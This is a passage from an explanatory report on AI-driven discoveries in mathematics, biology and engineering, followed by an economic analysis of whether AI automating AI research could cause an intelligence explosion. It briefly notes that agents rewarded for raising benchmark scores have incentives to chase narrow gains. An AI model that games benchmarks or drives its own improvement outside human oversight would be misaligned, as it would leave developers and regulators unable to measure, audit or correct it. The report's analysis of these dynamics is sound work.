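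The same month, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon used ChatGPT to write a formal Lean proof of a counterexample they had found to the conjecture in Erdős problem 707. Lean FRO lists the problem as resolved with a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning one that a person got an AI model to write. While writing their paper, Alexeev and Mixon discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Lean could not have revealed this, because it checks whether a proof is valid and does not search for earlier results.

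The later results are harder to explain as ones that were already known. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Understanding AI calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved.

### Exams and open problems

Scores on fixed sets of problems show how often models fail, which announcements of successes don't. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI removed or corrected faulty problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but these changes can't explain most of such a large rise.

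These problems are meant to be research-level, but each has an answer that its author already knows, so a model can do very well without discovering anything new. Epoch AI has also tested models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open. Within a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them.

The gap between 97.6% and 3% may be partly due to difficulty, not just to the answers being unknown. People who write test problems choose ones whose solutions they can find, while some open problems may be far harder than anything on the test. Astra might also have solved more open problems with more computing. AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for the most famous problems, according to estimates that Globes relays from the BBC. Still, 3% is probably a better guide to how often a current model can solve an open problem on a modest budget.

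Companies may be announcing only the few problems that happened to suit AI. thezvi persuasively argues that this explanation works less well for the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the problem whose solution by AI would matter most. But the proof doesn't show that Claude could have done the same without Alpöge. In August, with a different person guiding it, Claude made real progress but didn't find a proof.

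### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics suits language models unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and the proof checker Lean can reject a wrong one. Claude could therefore risk proposing something as bold as a chain of √X theta lifts, since a failure would have wasted only some time and computing. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

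Success in mathematics is weak evidence that the same systems can invent a new battery, but much stronger evidence against the claim that they can only recombine text they have seen. No text contained a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the leading experts hadn't been able to put one together from everything they had read.

The proof is built partly from known theorems, as human proofs are, and Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results it uses. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A critic who dismisses such a connection as mere recombination would also have to dismiss much of the best work that mathematicians have done.

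## Results in the natural sciences and engineering

AI's results in the natural sciences and engineering are harder to judge than the Riemann proof, partly because a single experiment rarely settles a question. A computer can check a finished proof, but a biologist has to grow cells to test an idea, and an engineer has to build something and see whether it breaks. It is also hard to know whether a finding is new, because another laboratory may have it in an unpublished notebook.

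### A pattern in a virus

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the finding to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Biologists use such enzymes in many laboratory tests and look for new ones in databases of natural DNA sequences. Software usually does the searching, but it finds only the features that someone specified. An expert reading the sequences might notice unexpected features, but there are far too many sequences to read. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked whether language models could do some of this reading.

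The scientists asked Claude to find "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They narrowed these down to 3,500 and then to 20. One agent had noticed a row of repeated sequences, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. A neighbouring gene coded for a protein of unknown function. The agent reported that it had found a new biological system, which Anthropic named ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

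The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then found in experiments that the repeats produce a lot of RNA in separate pieces during an infection. This suggests that the enzyme might work with many different RNAs, but the scientists don't yet know what the system does.

People chose the problem and did the laboratory tests, while an agent spotted the pattern. The request was fairly open, though. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said the system had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that experts were guiding it. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and Yoon used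 to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

### Who found it first

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, a reverse transcriptase of this kind and the stretch of DNA next to it, in a phage named MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of one system.

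A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the group's claim that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate there, had put drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material into his private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

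Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and Anthropic denies having used it. He sees two possible explanations. Information about his research may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second more plausible.

The first explanation would be more damaging to the claim that Claude discovered anything, because the agent might have been recalling the system. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence against this. In their records, Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the repeats, and they traced this behaviour to internal signals in the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. I think the agent probably did notice the pattern. But if the model had already learned about the system, it might have been more inclined to look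 there, and outsiders can't check the training data.

If the Copenhagen group's account is right, ART was already known but had not been published. It isn't an invention yet, because nobody has made it do anything useful. That step can take a long time, as it did with CRISPR, where about 25 years passed between the first sighting of the repeats and the 2012 work that used CRISPR to cut chosen DNA sequences.

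### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist gives the system a research goal. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the hypotheses then compete in a tournament.

Google's first description of the system, from February 2025, explained that it rates hypotheses much as chess federations rate players. An agent compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, which gains points from the other. Under the standard chess formula, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

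1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it loses, it drops more points than it would against an equally rated one. The system then refines and combines the highest-rated hypotheses and runs more comparisons.

Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept improving in automated evaluations as the system used more computing. A language model compares the hypotheses in these evaluations, so an experiment is still needed to find out whether a highly rated one is true. Co-Scientist helped identify existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and these worked on cells in the laboratory. According to Nature Asia, such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

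Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Peltz's team chose the disease and asked specifically about chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA. PsyPost reports that the team used a single prompt. Co-Scientist recommended three types of drug and guided the steps for testing them. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three significantly reduced scarring in the team's laboratory experiments.

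Two successes out of three drug suggestions is a very good result, but it is less surprising if the drugs were already promising. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs' effect on scarring was well established and the finding was not new.

### An answer that was already in pieces

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns how one family of mobile DNA got into many different species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage to get into a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only some species. Experiments by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London showed that the shells can pick up tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different hosts.

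Before publishing this result, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the right answer first within two days. His team had worked on the subject for about a decade, and newspapers reported that AI had solved a ten-year mystery in 48 hours.

*New Scientist* then pointed out that the team had reported in a 2023 paper that this DNA steals phage tails, and that Co-Scientist had received the paper. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The system may have found the answer partly because it ignored that restriction. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, "but in different bits".

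Joining published findings could still count as a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in blood thickness, while another linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody had published the connection between fish oil and the syndrome. King (2026) cites this in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as classic work showing that new hypotheses can be implicit in the literature.

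The "already in print" objection is therefore only partly right, because the steps had been published but the conclusion hadn't. The comparison of two days with ten years is much more misleading. Penadés's team spent much of the ten years working out which question to ask and running the experiments that showed the answer was correct. Co-Scientist started with a good question and didn't have to prove its answer. That answer was new to the system, but the team already knew it.

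### Proteins that stick to a target

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026) describes an attempt to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. A binder can be the starting point for a drug if, for example, it blocks a protein that contributes to a disease. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 each produced designs with little human involvement after the first prompt, and laboratory tests showed which designs attached to their targets.

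Claude designed protein binders that worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs succeeded, or about 27%, and that 10–15% is typical in this field. Success rates ranged from 0% to 90% by target.

The overall success rate matters more than the 14 targets. With an average of 88 designs per target, even a 10% success rate would give a more than 99.9% chance of at least one binder for a given target. This assumes that all targets are equally difficult, which the results show they aren't. A higher success rate means paying for fewer tests. However, nobody tested a conventional team and Claude on the same targets under the same conditions, so the comparison with 10–15% is rough.

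People chose the targets, most of which came from a standard set that researchers had already studied extensively, and two of which were new. Claude operated existing protein-design software, so the people who built that software deserve some of the credit for the designs. The proteins may never have existed before, but it is less clear whether any would count as inventions, because a skilled designer would expect this method to produce some binders. Turning a binder into a drug would also take much more work, since a binder may attach perfectly to its target and still have no effect on the disease, or be harmful.

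### Half a million lines in 11 days

In 2026, a group of Claude agents working under one engineer translated Bun, a program with 535,496 lines of code, into another programming language in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, which runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web.

This works out at about 48,700 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines every second for eight hours a day, so nobody could have reviewed the whole translation carefully in that time. A project like this depends on automatic checks. The new program should do the same thing as the original, so a computer can give both the same input and compare the results. When the results differ, an agent can find the mistake and try again.

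Translating Bun is impressive engineering, but it isn't invention. Bun's developers had already decided what it should do and solved the main design problems, and everyone knew a working version was possible. Agents may have found some clever solutions, since two programming languages can handle memory in very different ways, but the goal was a program that behaved like the old one.

The bent antenna that NASA launched in 2006 had no earlier design to copy, and nobody had known that its shape would work well. A simulator had to predict how each version would perform, and engineers then had to build the antenna and measure it.

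### Why experiments take so long

Suppose an AI system proposes a new material for a battery that should last 1,000 charges. If charging and discharging the battery takes eight hours each time, the test takes 333 days. FunSearch tried around a million programs to find its collection of 512 cards. Testing a million materials this way would take more than 900 years, even in a laboratory that could test 1,000 batteries at once.

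The results are also noisy. Two batteries from the same batch can have different lifetimes because of tiny manufacturing differences. If lifetimes typically vary by 10% and the new material improves them by 5%, the laboratory needs about 63 batteries of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. For a 2.5% improvement, it needs about 250 of each. Searching for small gains one after another would therefore be very slow, even though search methods such as AlphaEvolve build on small gains.

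Some of what scientists know isn't written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded using only published instructions. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even those people didn't always know which details mattered. A language model trained on the papers would have had the same trouble. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that AI in biology will eventually need robots for the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that from what he has seen, such robots aren't close.

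### Testing the whole cycle

Most science benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. DiscoveryWorld, which Peter Jansen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere released in 2024, tests whether an AI system can carry out a complete cycle of research in a simulated world. In one task, colonists on a distant planet are falling ill, and the system must find out why by forming a hypothesis, collecting samples, using instruments and drawing a conclusion. The benchmark gives separate scores for completing the task, taking the right steps and discovering the explanation, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks.

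The best AI agents of the time completed about a fifth of the harder tasks, while people with advanced science degrees completed about two-thirds. These scores are much too old to show what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do. A more recent benchmark, OpenAI's FrontierScience, tests only the reasoning part of research. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the benchmark's olympiad-style questions but 25% on the more open-ended research tasks.

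Even a perfect score on DiscoveryWorld would leave much of scientific research untested. Its designers decided what makes the simulated colonists ill, so there is always an answer that the simulated instruments can reveal. Researchers in real laboratories have no such guarantee. A benchmark that used real experiments would be much more informative, but each attempt might take months.

### Machines that do the testing

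Optimists think automation will remove much of this delay, an idea older than language models. King led the development of Adam, a robot that he describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam studied yeast, using a logical model of what biologists already knew to propose hypotheses. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The results appeared in 2009.

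Adam could do this only in one small area of biology. Newer systems are more general but usually rely on people for the physical work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses two agents to search the literature and a third to analyse laboratory data and propose the next experiment. King thinks machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the main remaining problem is to combine them. He is a committed advocate of the idea and says progress towards AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

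Software can also make each test shorter. In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, with an error of about 9%. The following year, Peter Attia and colleagues used such predictions to search 224 ways of charging a battery quickly. They found good ones in 16 days, whereas testing them all in full would have taken more than 500. This is strong evidence that simulation and prediction can replace a lot of slow testing, but every battery was of the same type. For a completely new material, the laboratory would first have to run the long tests to check whether the predictions were reliable.

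An automated laboratory can also make mistakes faster than people notice them. In 2023 the team at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The laboratory lacked a reliable way to check its results. The software that identified materials from X-ray measurements had made errors, in many cases classifying known materials as new.

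### Noticing and choosing

Others think that running experiments is the easier part of science to automate. King himself says that people are still better at practical laboratory judgment and at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". He also thinks nobody has worked out how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never gave it, which is close to what Boden meant by transforming the rules.

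The enzyme case is evidence against adding noticing anomalies to this list, as people often do, because the agent apparently spotted something odd that nobody had asked about. But the oddity was fairly recognisable, since CRISPR has made repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene one of the most famous patterns in biology, and the sequences were already in a database. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after seeing that bacteria weren't growing near some mould on a contaminated dish. An automated laboratory might have recorded the dish as a failed experiment and thrown it away, unless someone had given it a camera and instructions to examine the dish.

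The evidence is stronger for choosing problems. People picked reverse transcriptases, liver fibrosis, the question about bacterial DNA and the binder targets, and none of these projects tested whether AI could have picked something equally worthwhile. Faster laboratories would make poor choices matter less, because a system could try many leads and drop the bad ones within days. This would help less in medicine, where clinical trials would still be slow and about nine out of ten drugs that enter them never reach patients.

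## The argument that AI doing AI research would speed itself up

AI research avoids most of the delays of medicine and battery design because its experiments are computer programs. An agent can change how a small model learns, run the training and see the result the same day. If AI systems became good at this work, they could help build systems that are even better at it, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement comes faster than the last. Others think the difficulty of finding improvements will grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

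### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
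3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

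Good left step 4 implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out. Step 5 is the weak one because it doesn't follow from the others. The machines could keep improving without an explosion. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better, but each design takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten designs take 1,023 years, and the last machine is only 2.6 times as good as the original.

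*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something it needs, such as data. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that an AI might decide not to build a more powerful AI because it would have to control it, just as people do.

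### The same chips, more researchers

Current versions of the argument don't require a machine that is better than people at everything. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research. Better network designs, training methods, data and harnesses would then make AI more capable on the chips companies already have.

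Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model as research agents, and the agents find a way to do the same work with half the computing power. The company can now run 200,000 copies, or use the freed chips to train a better model. Without buying more chips, it then has more or better researchers to look for the next improvement.

Software matters most here because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a better model can start work almost immediately. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

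*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a technical report on what might follow AGI, describes three ways for AI to improve AI. Systems can change the code, which the report compares to genetic evolution. They can also generate better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself, or specialise and work in teams.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so they often misunderstand each other. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others mean only fully autonomous improvement or growth that keeps accelerating. In the broadest sense, it has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write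 code for the next. He adds that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have so far produced minor gains and no big creative leaps.

Researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale for AI development, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. The goal is "the last AI built by humans", which echoes Good, but the researchers are also interested in cutting the cost of developing AI. Their preprint of 10 September has not been peer reviewed. A scale like this shows how much of the work AI does, but not whether progress is speeding up, because an AI could do all the research itself and still make slower progress each year.

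### A model of growth

Economists often study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI software, it says:

growth rate of A = k × R^p / A^b

A is software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing can achieve. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p is the return to effort. If p is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, but if p is 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

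Ideas get harder to find in most industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research might be different because better AI software can do the work of the extra researchers.

If AI does all the research and the chips stay the same, doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(p − b). Progress accelerates if p is greater than b, that is, if r = p/b is greater than 1.

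Suppose p is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 4 months. If r is 2, then b is 0.5 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 4 months, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into about 14 months, like the ever-faster repeats in the Navier–Stokes proof. If r is 0.5, then b is 2 and the first three doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months.

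| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Software efficiency after a year | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times the start | never |
| 1 | the same | 8 times | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 times | 37 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 48 times | 14 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 68 times | 14 months |

The infinite result can't be literally true. With r at 2, the 30th doubling would take less than eight minutes, which isn't long enough to test anything. By then the software would also be a billion times as efficient as at the start, so a job that now takes a billion calculations would take one. Real programs can only be sped up so much. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can get at most twice as fast.

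A value of r above 1 therefore predicts a period of acceleration, but r will probably fall as the easy gains run out. Even a short period could matter, since ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, though nobody knows how many doublings are possible.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from historical data on three areas of AI research, with central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

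But Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in their own numbers. The uncertainty ranges include values below 1, and the data are poor. For language models, they estimated research effort by counting published papers on language technology, which leaves out companies' unpublished work and ideas that came from other areas of AI.

A simpler calculation shows how much the answer depends on the data. When software improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The value of r is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives an r of 1.

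However, they also list estimates of software progress that range from a factor of 2.5 a year, for pretraining at the largest scale, to a factor of 10 a year, for all of AI development. If effort triples each year, r is about 0.8 with the low estimate and 2.1 with the high one. In the model, progress would gradually slow down with an r of 0.8 but become infinite in just over a year with an r of 2.1, and the available data aren't enough to determine which would happen.

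### Work that people still have to do

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times as fast.

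A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it might not last. Suppose p and b are both 1, and effort jumps tenfold and then stays there. The first doubling takes 12 days instead of 4 months, but each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In less than four months, the software is ten times as efficient and improving no faster than before the jump. Effort has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, and it can't while people remain the limit.

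The same thing can happen within the software. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes only one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up only until the part that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the cost.

Optimists reply that the share of work left to people won't stay at 10%. If it falls to 1%, the maximum speed-up is a hundredfold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result depends on the pace of automation,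 and Chan and colleagues say that researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

One possible obstacle is choosing what to work on, which people did in nearly all the AI discoveries of recent years. This may take up only a small share of a researcher's time, but it would still limit the speedup if no AI could do it. If it takes two days out of 100, for example, projects could never go more than 50 times as fast.

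### Experiments need chips

A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and those chips would also have to run the researchers themselves. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

The benefit of adding researchers depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the computing for experiments stays the same. If every idea needs the same fixed amount of computing, the extra researchers add nothing. If researchers and computing contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research effort might grow by √100, or tenfold. If thinking can fully replace experiments, it might grow about fiftyfold.

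In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out which case is closest to the truth. They looked at how leading AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as the relative prices changed. One version of their analysis suggested that researchers and computing can replace each other quite well, but another, which allowed for the growing size of the leading models, suggested that they can't. The two economists later joined Cunningham's team, which describes the findings as inconclusive in its paper.

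The main disagreement is about how much small experiments can reveal. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most past gains in efficiency came from a few innovations that help large models much more than small ones, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If the next big ideas are like that, researchers without more chips might miss them, because they would look useless in small experiments. These researchers also couldn't benefit fully from ideas that work only in models larger than their chips can train.

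On the other hand, Hoffmann's team derived its scaling law from hundreds of fairly small models and used it to choose the design of a much larger one. AIs doing research might get better at such predictions and waste fewer experiments on bad ideas. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. None of this shows that the obstacle will disappear, but it makes it hard to say where progress would stop.

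Companies are also buying chips very quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which is a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires new factories and power stations, but it makes a permanent shortage of computing power less likely. It could stall if local opposition blocks data centres or the money runs out.

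Companies could settle much of this argument by randomly varying how many staff and how much computing power research teams get, then comparing the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of some of the staff, or asking managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

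### Training takes time

A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI researchers needed such a run, there could be at most about four generations a year. In the example with r at 2, the second doubling takes less than three months, so AI in the model would soon improve faster than anyone could train new generations.

Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model with further reinforcement learning or a better harness instead of pretraining a new one. They can also shorten pretraining by using more efficient methods. A method that needs half the computing to reach the same ability takes half as long on the same chips.

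Developers may prefer to use the savings to train a more capable model that takes just as long, as they often have in the past. They also need time to test each model for safety. Training time would probably limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, but it seems less likely to prevent AI from making several years' progress in one year.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated from Epoch's data that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort to keep the growth rate from falling, so each one-point gain has to increase effort by about 15%.

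They then compared this threshold with what AI has done for researchers so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

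The paper concludes that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, although the effect of each point seems to be growing. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which makes this conclusion look safer. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

But the threshold is as uncertain as r. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the same formula gives a threshold of about 8% per point, just under the 9% that Anthropic's engineers reported. METR, where Cunningham and Whitfill work, calls the calculation "very loose" and says nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

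Tests of AI agents doing AI research suggest that they still mostly find the easier improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly spent on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, they made only small contributions.

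*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot greatly speeds up the harvest at first, but once the low branches are bare, people with ladders have to pick the rest without its help. A taller robot could keep helping, so the important question is whether new models reach higher or only pick the low branches faster.

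### Twenty-two authors

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, attracted attention partly because of who wrote it. Its 22 authors include three Turing Award winners (Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

They agree with Cunningham's team that AI hasn't yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. After reviewing the obstacles, they conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence. This means only that an explosion could happen, since a pathway can fit the evidence mainly because there is so little of it. For example, they say they have no direct evidence on training time.

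AI companies benefit when investors believe that AI will soon build itself, so readers have reason to be wary of authors who work for them. However, the paper also recommends that governments require reports from these companies and consider placing outside auditors inside them, which doesn't obviously promote the companies. It recommends this mainly because the companies hold most of the data needed to measure the feedback. For instance, neither this paper nor Cunningham's has figures for how much the companies spend on running AI researchers.

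In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) agrees that AI's current abilities in programming, mathematics and long projects make recursive self-improvement plausible. But he argues that researchers don't even have a clear framework for thinking about what it would lead to.

### Whether general intelligence has to come first

Good's argument starts with a machine that outperforms people at everything, so it can't explain how such a machine would be developed. The modern version can start much earlier, because a system could be excellent at AI research and still be unable to do other things people can, such as loading a dishwasher.

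*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes when AI research would speed itself up, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of making progress. Whether this happens depends on AI development as a whole, so it doesn't have to begin at a particular level of ability. It could begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and fast progress alone doesn't prove that it has begun.

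But a loop that starts with today's systems may not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI software from the broad abilities that most other work needs. AI could keep improving at making training cheaper, and at related tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and mathematics, while making little progress at judging a business plan or running a laboratory.

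The abilities that critics say are missing, such as continual learning and a good model of the physical world, might need the kind of new ideas that agents have rarely produced. If LeCun is right that predicting tokens is the wrong approach, a loop that makes token prediction a thousand times more efficient won't fix it. A person or system would have to try a different approach and stick with it through poor early results, which an agent rewarded for raising this month's benchmark score has little reason to do.

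Still, researchers can turn some of the missing abilities into tests. A company could ask its agents to develop a model that learns a new skill every week and still has them all at the end of the year, or one that learns language from as few words as a child hears. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmarks might discover a broad ability, such as learning from very little data or continuing to update its parameters while in use.

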